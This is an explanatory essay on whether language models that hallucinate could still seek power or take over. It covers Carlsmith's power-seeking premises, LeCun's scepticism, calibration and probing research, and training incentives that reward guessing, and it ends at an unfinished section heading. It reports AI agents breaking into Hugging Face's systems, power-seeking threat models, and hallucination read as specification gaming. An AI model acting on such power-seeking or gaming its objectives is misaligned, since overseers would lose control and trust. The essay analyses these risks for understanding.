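# Truth-tracking and AI takeover: could a model that cannot tell true from false still seek power?

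## The argument that an unreliable model cannot take over

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and even the best of them sometimes produce false statements in a completely confident tone. Some researchers also worry about *takeover*, an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Sceptics often argue that software that cannot tell true from false could not outmanoeuvre humanity, so the worry about takeover is misplaced, at least for software of this kind. This intuitive argument combines several claims about knowledge, planning and power, some of which may be true even if others are false.

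The unreliability of AI models is easy to document. In June 2025 a lawyer defending a trademark suit in New York filed a brief that cited 60 court rulings, 14 of which an AI system had invented. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer admitted that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and had never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, he sent a reply that also looked AI-generated and contained another false citation. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a crowd-sourced database of court documents with such errors, which held 1,600 examples from 35 countries when The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) described it.

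The software in the New York case only wrote text for a person to file. Its brief makes a takeover by similar software hard to picture, but an *agent* chooses actions over many steps to bring about some result. Whether such a system could be dangerous in that role depends partly on how people build agents out of language models.

### From language model to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts the next token well. The model writes an essay by predicting one token, appending it, and predicting again. Developers then train the model further, often on human ratings of its answers, which can make the output more truthful. But the original prediction task rewards likely text, which can be false. Charlotin explains the fake rulings by noting that legal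 citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill the template with a case that never happened. Researchers call a confident false statement a *hallucination* when nothing in the model's input or training supports it.

The model becomes an agent when an ordinary program connects it to tools, such as a search engine, a command line or an email account. The model can then write commands in an agreed format. The program runs each command, adds the result to the model's input and requests the next output, until the task ends or somebody stops it. A legal agent built this way could query a database for each of the 60 citations, find no match for 14 of them, and rewrite the brief. It could also skip the queries or misread the results. An agent's mistakes can include actions such as deleting a file, as well as the false sentences a model might write in a chat window.

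Agents of this kind are already doing consequential things. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) discusses the incident with one of the field's leading sceptics in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

A break-in falls far short of a takeover. People who worry about takeover connect the two through *power-seeking*, meaning active efforts by an AI system to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend. By "power" the philosopher Joe Carlsmith means roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which would include money and computing resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he bases the worry on the hypothesis that capable planners would by default have a reason to acquire such things, whatever their other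 goals. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident, which leaves contamination that is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

### The argument in premises

The published versions of the sceptical argument are looser than the following, but this is roughly what they come to.

1. Takeover needs strategic competence, the ability to carry a plan through in a changing world where other parties respond.
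2. Strategic competence needs reliable truth discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones.
3. Language models lack reliable truth discrimination.
4. So language models cannot take over.

The logic is fine. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Borella (2026), writing on the patent-law blog Patent Docs, provides nearly all the parts of this argument. A large language model (LLM) writing an essay makes hundreds of educated guesses, some very good and some embarrassingly wrong, and "The LLM cannot tell the two apart," which is premise 3 almost word for word. Borella also links accuracy to competence by imagining an AI system in charge of building a nuclear power plant, with tens of thousands of interdependent decisions to make. A hallucination rate of two percent would be catastrophic there, since it would mean 400 wrong decisions out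 of 20,000.

Borella uses the power plant to argue that people will have to stay in charge of critical systems. The example applies to takeover only if seizing power leaves about as little room for error as building a reactor. He also gives other reasons, including the clumsiness of robots and the likelihood that societies will regulate AI. He concludes that the apocalypse is "almost certainly" not coming, which is a weaker claim than the "cannot" in line 4.

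TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) made a blunter version of the argument three years earlier. It cites two lawyers who faced sanctions over a ChatGPT brief with six fabricated cases, and soon afterwards concludes: "Guessing the next word is just not sufficient to take over the world." It later argues explicitly that language models could not cause an extinction-level event because they learn from fallible humans and get a substantial amount wrong. On this view, bigger models could not cause one either, because they would still be word predictors.

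Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, reaches a similar conclusion but focuses less on false sentences than on the consequences of actions. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their own actions. In his terms, they lack a *world model*, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a world model can plan by predicting the results of possible actions before it acts.

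LeCun has repeated the point to audiences on three continents this year. He told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris in September that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul in October, he dismissed AI takeover as science fiction, saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and does not understand the real world well enough, according to a Korean news report, 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026).

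This is arguably the better form of the argument, because it depends on the ability to predict what one's actions will do, which a planner plainly uses, rather than the ability to tell true from false. But as LeCun himself pointed out at Brown, producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". A model without foresight could be less likely to take over but more likely to cause accidents.

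Some people who worry about AI also offer this kind of reassurance, but only about current models. In *Hallucinations and Existential Threats*, a blog post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Samar Abbas Nawaz (2023) warned that further development of language models might turn out badly for society, but allowed that they might pose no grave threat "in their current bullshitting phase". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of these models, told an interviewer that extinction did not concern him much, "at least for now" (Taipei Times, 2023). He was worried instead that companies were building systems they could not control very well. LeCun's reassurance is also temporary in a sense. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build AI with world models, and if it succeeds, his reason for calm will not apply to its products.

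### The accuracy requirement in Carlsmith's conditions

One might expect people who fear takeover to deny that accuracy matters. Carlsmith, who wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, does nothing of the sort. His report sets out a six-premise case for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave the whole chain a probability of about 5% in 2021 and raised that to above 10% a year later. The case concerns systems that meet three conditions:

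- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It has objectives, and it uses models of the world to work out plans for reaching them, which it then carries out.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models it plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the real-world environment.

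Carlsmith's case for concern includes an accuracy requirement, which he calls strategic awareness. Premise 2 therefore has support on both sides of the dispute. Anyone who answers the sceptics by saying that truth has nothing to do with takeover would also be disagreeing with Carlsmith.

However, Carlsmith requires much less than premise 2 does. His rough test is whether a system's models would let it answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as humans can. Humans answer such questions imperfectly, and Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees. The condition also doesn't require accuracy on unrelated subjects such as trademark precedents, so a system might get a quarter of its citations wrong and still understand reasonably well what more computing power would let it do.

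Conversely, a system can be accurate in one domain without being accurate in others. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans very well but fails Carlsmith's test because its models cover only the Go board.

Premise 2 requires a general ability to tell true claims from false ones reliably, but the condition Carlsmith concedes requires only a decent picture of one topic, power. If the general and topical abilities always occur together, the sceptics can use his condition as it stands. If a system can have a decent picture of power while being very bad at judging claims about case law, they need further evidence about its grasp of power in particular.

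### What a model outputs, represents and acts on

People nearly always support premise 3 with examples of a model's text, such as a fake court ruling or a wrong date. But a model can be wrong in its output, in its internal representations (the information its internal states encode while it runs), or in whatever information steers its actions. An error in one of these does not guarantee an error in the others.

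A model's output may not reflect everything it represents internally. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) interviewed six AI researchers about the strength of that evidence. One remarked that classifying the falsehoods that language models generate is a matter of judgment. They could be a simple capability failure, meaning the model has no better information to give. They could also be *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designers wanted. On that reading, the model produced plausible text because training rewarded it, and an internal signal that the case was doubtful might have existed without affecting the output. Only the capability-failure reading directly supports premise 3.

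A single document rarely shows which reading is right. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotes in a draft brief. The lawyer asked Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The correction failed, as the judge found seven quotes in the filed brief that were either absent from the rulings or misrepresented them. The brief cannot show whether the model had any internal information that could have flagged the bad quotes.

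TechTalks points out that a model's printing the solution to a reasoning problem doesn't show that it can reason, since it may have absorbed similar solutions from its training text. Anyone who therefore considers correct output weak evidence of what goes on inside a model should also be careful about inferring too much from incorrect output.

The gap between representation and action matters as much. Carlsmith points out that even if a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, contained sufficiently sophisticated models of the world, it would have to *use* them to generate plans before it counted as strategically aware. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not qualify. Knowledge that never affects what a system does poses no threat of takeover. An agent can also act on better information than its first draft contained, as when the legal agent reads "no match" and drops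 the citation. Output can also be false while the representation and the action are both accurate, as when a system lies competently.

### Disposition, attempt and success

"Cannot take over" is a claim about success. Two earlier claims are that a system is disposed to seek power and that it actually tries. Carlsmith's premises separate the three. One is that it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they could meet in use, than to build systems that would on some inputs but still look attractive to deploy. The next is that some systems of the second kind will meet those inputs and seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total. The one after that is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Hadshar divides the argument similarly, with separate evidence needed for misaligned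 goals, power-seeking and human disempowerment.

Borella's two percent concerns whether a long project would succeed, and leaves open whether a system would start one. For instance, a model with a confused picture of its surroundings might try to copy itself to a server that does not exist. The attempt would fail, but premises 1 to 3 could all be true even if such attempts happened every week.

Other sceptical arguments concern whether a model would be disposed to seek power, and have little to do with hallucination. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes language models as "prediction without steering" and argues that the parts of an agent that set goals and plan are conventional software that engineers write and can inspect. If that is right, a model that recalls case law perfectly would be no more inclined to seek power than one that invents rulings. TechTalks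 argues that the well-known scenario of a machine that wrecks the world to make paperclips is contradictory, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to invent new methods but not intelligent enough to reconsider a silly goal.

LeCun's reading of the Hugging Face break-in is similar. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments meant to contain them. He denied that the agents had any unintended aim but did not dispute that they got in.

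## What tracking the truth means, and how well models do it

Premise 3 holds that language models cannot reliably tell true from false. People who say this may mean that a model's answers do not depend on the facts, that its confidence is no guide to its accuracy, or that it has no beliefs at all. The evidence on these claims is uneven, and one of the better-known findings counts against the premise.

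### Nozick's two conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known account of what it takes for a belief to depend on the facts. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued that a true belief amounts to knowledge only if it *tracks* the truth, which involves two conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- **Adherence.** If circumstances were slightly different but the claim were still true, the person would still believe it.

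If a clock has stopped at ten past four, someone who looks at it at exactly that time may correctly believe that it is ten past four. The belief isn't sensitive to the truth, because they would have believed the same thing if they had looked at half past.

A model that has memorised Albert Einstein's birthday, 14 March, is sensitive to the fact. It learned the date from other people's writing, much as most people who know it did. If Einstein had been born on 15 March, his biographers would have written that date, developers would have trained the model on those biographies, and the model would now output 15 March. The model probably meets the adherence condition too, because the date appears so often in the training text that a reworded question will still retrieve it.

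Memorisation stops working when the facts change after training. A model that learned who runs a company will keep naming that person after she resigns, because its parameters were fixed before she left. Memorisation also fails when the training text contains errors that people would repeat whatever the facts were, such as popular myths.

Nozick added that we must hold the method constant when asking what the person would have believed. This matters for agents, which often have more than one method available. The agent's answer is insensitive to the chief executive's resignation if it recalls the name, but sensitive if it looks the name up in a current register and copies it correctly, even though the underlying model is the same. Whether a model tracks the truth therefore depends on the subject, the date and the method.

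Researchers rarely test Nozick's conditions directly, because they can't change past facts to see whether a model's beliefs would change too. They usually collect many claims they already know to be true or false and check how well a model's confidence in each claim matches whether it is true.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

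The usual measure of *discrimination* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true claim higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

A model can have either property without the other. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true. Model A gives every claim 50% confidence, while Model B gives 99% to each true claim and 90% to each false one.

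| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 50% | 94.5% |
| Share of claims that are true | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.405 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user distinguish true claims from false ones. Model B is wildly overconfident, but a user who notices the pattern can separate all 100 claims into true and false without error by using 95% confidence as the cutoff. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, averages the squared distance between the confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). It ranks Model B below Model A, even though only Model B's confidence separates true claims from false ones.

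Premise 3 is about discrimination, so evidence that models are overconfident does not establish it. Calibration still matters for an agent that must decide whether to act now or check first. If Model B acted on every claim it rated above 80%, it would act on all 50 falsehoods.

### Whether models have beliefs

A sceptic could try to establish premise 3 without measuring anything. Nozick defines tracking as a property of beliefs, so a system without beliefs cannot track the truth. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) works through the arguments on both sides.

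To know something is to believe it, so models would have beliefs if they had knowledge. Hofweber and colleagues argue that reliably giving correct answers, such as the capital of France, is not enough to show that models have knowledge. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

In their main argument against attributing beliefs to models, they grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but argue that these states might still not be beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, which is not true of every representation. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, an internal state does its job if it helps with the prediction, whether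 or not it is accurate. Likewise, a false but simpler world model would be an improvement if it predicted the text better.

Hofweber and colleagues think this argument works only against models that have been through pretraining and nothing else. Fine-tuning on human ratings rewards truthfulness among other qualities, so truth can become part of what the internal states are for. A camera feed could have the same effect, as could training text that developers selected for being true. The weak point, which the authors concede, is that raters reward what they believe to be true. (One could say the same about schoolteachers.)

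They then ask whether such models fall under coherence norms, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its negation. Humans learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a pretrained model learns from internet text, which is full of them, so there is no obvious reason it should be consistent. Once fine-tuning makes truth part of the aim, however, two contradictory states cannot both succeed, and the model can be criticized as irrational. If that is right, the model's states are subject to the same standards as human beliefs, which is a better reason to call them beliefs than the model's ability to recall facts such as the capital of France.

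To talk about how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues define its credence in a claim *p*. They put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to all forms of yes, *as(p)*, and to all forms of no, *ds(p)*:

*cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))*

If the model assigns 60% probability to some form of yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasive replies, its credence is 60/80, or 75%. The definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and the authors say it would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

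The dispute about the word "belief" may not matter much for premise 3. Researchers can calculate this number for any language model whose probabilities are available, including a purely pretrained one, and check whether it is higher for truths than for falsehoods. A system could do well on that test without having beliefs in the demanding sense, just as chess programs win games without them.

### Truth signals inside the model

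Besides checking a model's answers, researchers can test whether it distinguishes true from false by training a *probe*. This is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a sentence. If a probe can sort true sentences from false ones using only those numbers, the model contains information about truth, whatever it outputs.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on true and false sentences about several topics and tested it on a topic they had left out. It classified 71% to 83% of the sentences correctly, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that simple true and false statements fall on different sides of a direction in the space of activations. Changing those activations made the model treat false statements as true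 and vice versa. This suggests that the model uses the signal, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show.

Levinstein and Herrmann later found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that probes of this type failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to sentences containing "not". A probe that had really found truth should have handled negation. Bürger and colleagues argued in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that a second direction, which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative, explains the failure, and that a probe using both directions does much better. Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes for a model's errors carried over poorly from one kind of task to another. They also found cases where the activations indicated the right answer while the model consistently output a wrong one.

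So these models probably have no single internal signal of truth that works on every subject, but they do seem to have several partial ones, which are strongest for simple and familiar facts. Behavioural tests partly support this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and could evaluate their own answers. We would not expect any of this if premise 3 were true without exceptions.

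### Measured reliability

The most current figures on hallucination come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 expert-level questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model can answer or decline. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are false.

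In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon had the test's highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 54, and Fable 5.1 scored 46.

One can estimate from these scores how often two of the models answer wrongly or decline to answer. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 10% or so. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one roughly two-thirds of the time. Carbon gets only about 59% right, but it gets about 5% wrong and declines nearly all the rest. When Carbon commits to an answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

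Carbon could hardly manage this without some signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. A low hallucination rate alone would not show that a model has such a signal, because a model can get a low rate by refusing nearly every question. In an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Carbon is a more convincing case because it declines many questions and also answers many correctly. Fable 5.1 shows that a model with more knowledge isn't necessarily better at admitting ignorance. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which had more knowledge than its rivals but admitted ignorance less often.

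#### Confidence against accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident 11 models from 2024 and 2025 said they were in their answers to six sets of questions. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering analyses afterwards. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the LSAT law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long found this "hard-easy effect" in people.

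Difficulty is hard to measure because tasks that people struggle with can be easy for a model. The researchers therefore built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It then guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. Models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

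The differences between models are more informative than the averages. Even the best possible guesses on LifeEval would succeed only 56.8% of the time, and nearly all the models came close to that:

| | Actual success | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% |

On LifeEval, Haiku 3 guessed lifespans about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro but was very poor at judging how likely its guesses were to be right. The study classed five models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. The 0.94 figure is strong evidence against the idea that a model's confidence has nothing to do with the truth, though LifeEval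 is a narrow test and the models may have seen the life tables in training. A model that is good at judging its guesses about strangers' lifespans might also still misjudge its own chances of success at a task.

#### Telling beliefs from facts

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) seems at first to support premise 3 very directly. An earlier study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), had raised the same concern about settings such as courtrooms, where a witness's belief may differ from the facts. Suzgun and colleagues' benchmark, KaBLE, includes prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. When X was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

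Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, investigated why by running this task on 10 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and varying the verb. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones.

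Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that models check whether X is true when the user has asked only whether the user believes X. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the traces mainly fact-checked the claim. For false claims, those traces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. This is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For questions with "believe" and three similar verbs, telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

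A model that could not tell true claims from false ones would treat both kinds alike in this test. The gap exists because the models can tell them apart, at least for the clear-cut statements in KaBLE, and whether a claim is true affects their answers even where it is irrelevant. Nguyen and Salim asked two of the models directly whether the claims were true, and the models answered correctly 81% and 85% of the time.

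The failure is still real. A system trying to outmanoeuvre people has to keep track of what they believe, including their false beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues reported that models did much better at this when the belief was attributed to a third person ("James believes that X"), with newer models reaching about 95% on false beliefs. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models, which may behave differently.

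#### Forecasting

The answers to all these tests, or something close to them, may have been in the training data. Questions about the future avoid this problem and are also closer to what a planner needs. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same unresolved questions to models and people and scores both once the outcomes are known. In October 2025 the institute gave superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25 before any adjustment, so the model was much closer to the best humans than to uninformed guessing. The institute's trend line at the time had models catching up with superforecasters around late 2026, though that trend may not continue.

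### Why training rewards guessing

Models often state falsehoods with confidence, even if they contain some information about what is true. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain this in two parts, one for each stage of training.

The part about pretraining is mathematical. Suppose that a model has learned from text with no errors in it at all. Divide the plausible texts it might generate into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Now use the model as a classifier, by counting a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and test this classifier on an even mix of valid texts and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

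*err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ*

where *err* is the share of the model's generated text that is wrong, *err_iiv* ("is it valid") is how often the classifier is wrong, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. So if a model is bad at recognising valid statements on some subject, it will generate at least about twice that rate of errors, provided that the other two terms are small.

The paper's main example is birthdays. They follow no pattern that would let anyone work out one they had never seen, so the classifier can do little better than chance. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. The remaining term is *δ*, which pretraining tends to make small. If the model could fit its training text better just by scaling certain probabilities up or down, training would normally have done that already. So the model generates wrong birthdays *because* it is calibrated,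 in the sense that it spreads its probability over dates about as widely as its ignorance warrants, and then has to output one of them. In a simplified setting, the paper shows that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts.

A pretrained model could in principle learn afterwards to say "I don't know", but it often doesn't, partly because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers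 choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess when unsure. Human raters may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, and it should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

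Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature*, how the usual scoring can hide an improvement. On the SimpleQA quiz, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three-quarters of it wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained more. They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model generates two independent answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. This reduced the number of wrong answers on all four, but also the number of right ones, so a developer who used it would score lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

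The safeguard works because wrong guesses tend to differ from one another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Any one of those answers would suggest a model that cannot tell truth from falsehood, but a program that compares all three can detect that the model is guessing. This fits the view of hallucination as specification gaming better than the view that it is pure incapacity, although an unlisted birthday involves some of both, since no signal, however good, can supply a date that was never in the data.

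### Whether the weakness will last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. In the book's online supplement, *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), they largely accept that hallucinations make current AIs weaker. They write that building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with a very low error rate, and that a system that makes things up is badly placed to do that. But they reply that "more reliable AIs will be made eventually", through tweaks to language models or a new design. They don't claim to know when. Reliability problems could hold AI back for years, or reliability could be the last missing piece, so that one clever idea takes AI systems past a critical threshold.

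This answer to "language models cannot take over" more or less concedes premise 3 for the models of 2025 and denies only that the premise will stay true. Whether that is enough depends on the trend, which so far favours Yudkowsky and Soares. According to Artificial Analysis, the highest net score on AA-Omniscience was 33 in April 2026 and 44 after GPT-6 Astra came out in September. It was 54 in October, by which time Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy, a change that lowered most models' scores. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that there is plenty of money in solving the problem. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists reliability among the leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this incentive can also be read as evidence against them, since a problem that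 has resisted several years of well-funded effort may be hard to solve.

Others argue that hallucination is inherent to language models. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that it will persist for as long as models work by predicting the next token, even when they can search the web. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* likewise maintains that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. The argument that sounds strongest is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale*. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's outputs and those of a computable function that gives the correct outputs, and prove that no language model can avoid it on all inputs.

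The proof is weaker evidence about takeover than it seems, because it shows only that some errors must exist, not how frequent they are or what they are about. An AI system that ran the world economy competently for a century would still satisfy the theorem if it got some contrived question wrong. Under such a strict definition, "I don't know" would presumably also count as a mismatch. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response and conclude instead that hallucination is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it could not write an essay. Developers want a system that is both broadly knowledgeable and honest about its gaps, and nobody has shown that such a system is impossible or that it will be built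 soon. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* still calls hallucination a fundamental challenge for all large language models.

Shao's own evidence suggests that "inherent" errors occur at very different rates. When researchers asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad, established consensus, only 0.6% of the academic references it gave were fabricated, far below what earlier studies had found. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text, but have almost no chance of correctly giving a birthday mentioned only once, in an obituary. Model rankings also vary by subject. In the spring 2026 edition of AA-Omniscience, models from three companies took first place across the six fields.

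The claim that "language models cannot track the truth" is therefore rarely correct unless it specifies a subject. The same model can be nearly flawless on capitals, decent on lifespans and hopeless on obscure birthdays, and it may do better on any of them if it can look things up. The subject that matters for takeover is the one in Carlsmith's condition, namely what gaining and keeping power would bring about. Quizzes about trivia, law and life expectancy don't measure how well models track the truth on that subject.

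## Whether false beliefs can guide successful action

Poor beliefs about power would guarantee that a system's plans fail only if strategic competence requires reliably telling true from false (premise 2). Philosophers have debated a similar claim since Plato. Evolutionary theorists also face a version of the question, because natural selection depends on what an organism does, whatever it believes.

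### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that someone who has never been to Larissa but has a correct opinion about which road leads there can guide travellers as well as someone who knows the road, for as long as he keeps that opinion. Socrates still sees a reason to prize knowledge, because people tend to lose their true opinions until they work out why they are true.

The guide with the opinion may be unable to tell a true opinion from a false one. If a stranger had told him to take the other road, he would have believed that instead, so he fails Nozick's sensitivity condition. He still gets to Larissa, because a single success requires only a true belief at the fork, which is much less than the general ability in premise 2. That ability starts to matter when he later has to guide people somewhere else, or when a traveller at the fork insists that he is wrong.

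The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that success is part of what makes a belief true. He gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. This behaviour is useful if and only if those caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey proposed that we might call it a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990, and philosophers now call it *success semantics*. On his account, a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire behind the action, whatever that desire is. For example, a true belief that a river is shallow should serve me well both when I want to wade across and when I want somewhere to dive and so keep walking.

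Mellor and Bradley apply a similar idea to single actions. Someone acts to bring about a result if she believes that acting will bring it about and that not acting won't. The action succeeds if and only if those two beliefs are true. Both are about consequences, which LeCun thinks today's agents cannot predict.

Success semantics has problems as a theory of meaning. For example, a true belief about the river doesn't guarantee a crossing, because the walker may have a heart attack halfway. Its defenders have revised it several times, but González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that the revisions leave problems unsolved. A sceptic about takeover, however, needs to show only that actions based on false beliefs about their consequences usually fail, which doesn't require a theory of meaning.

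### Plantinga's tiger

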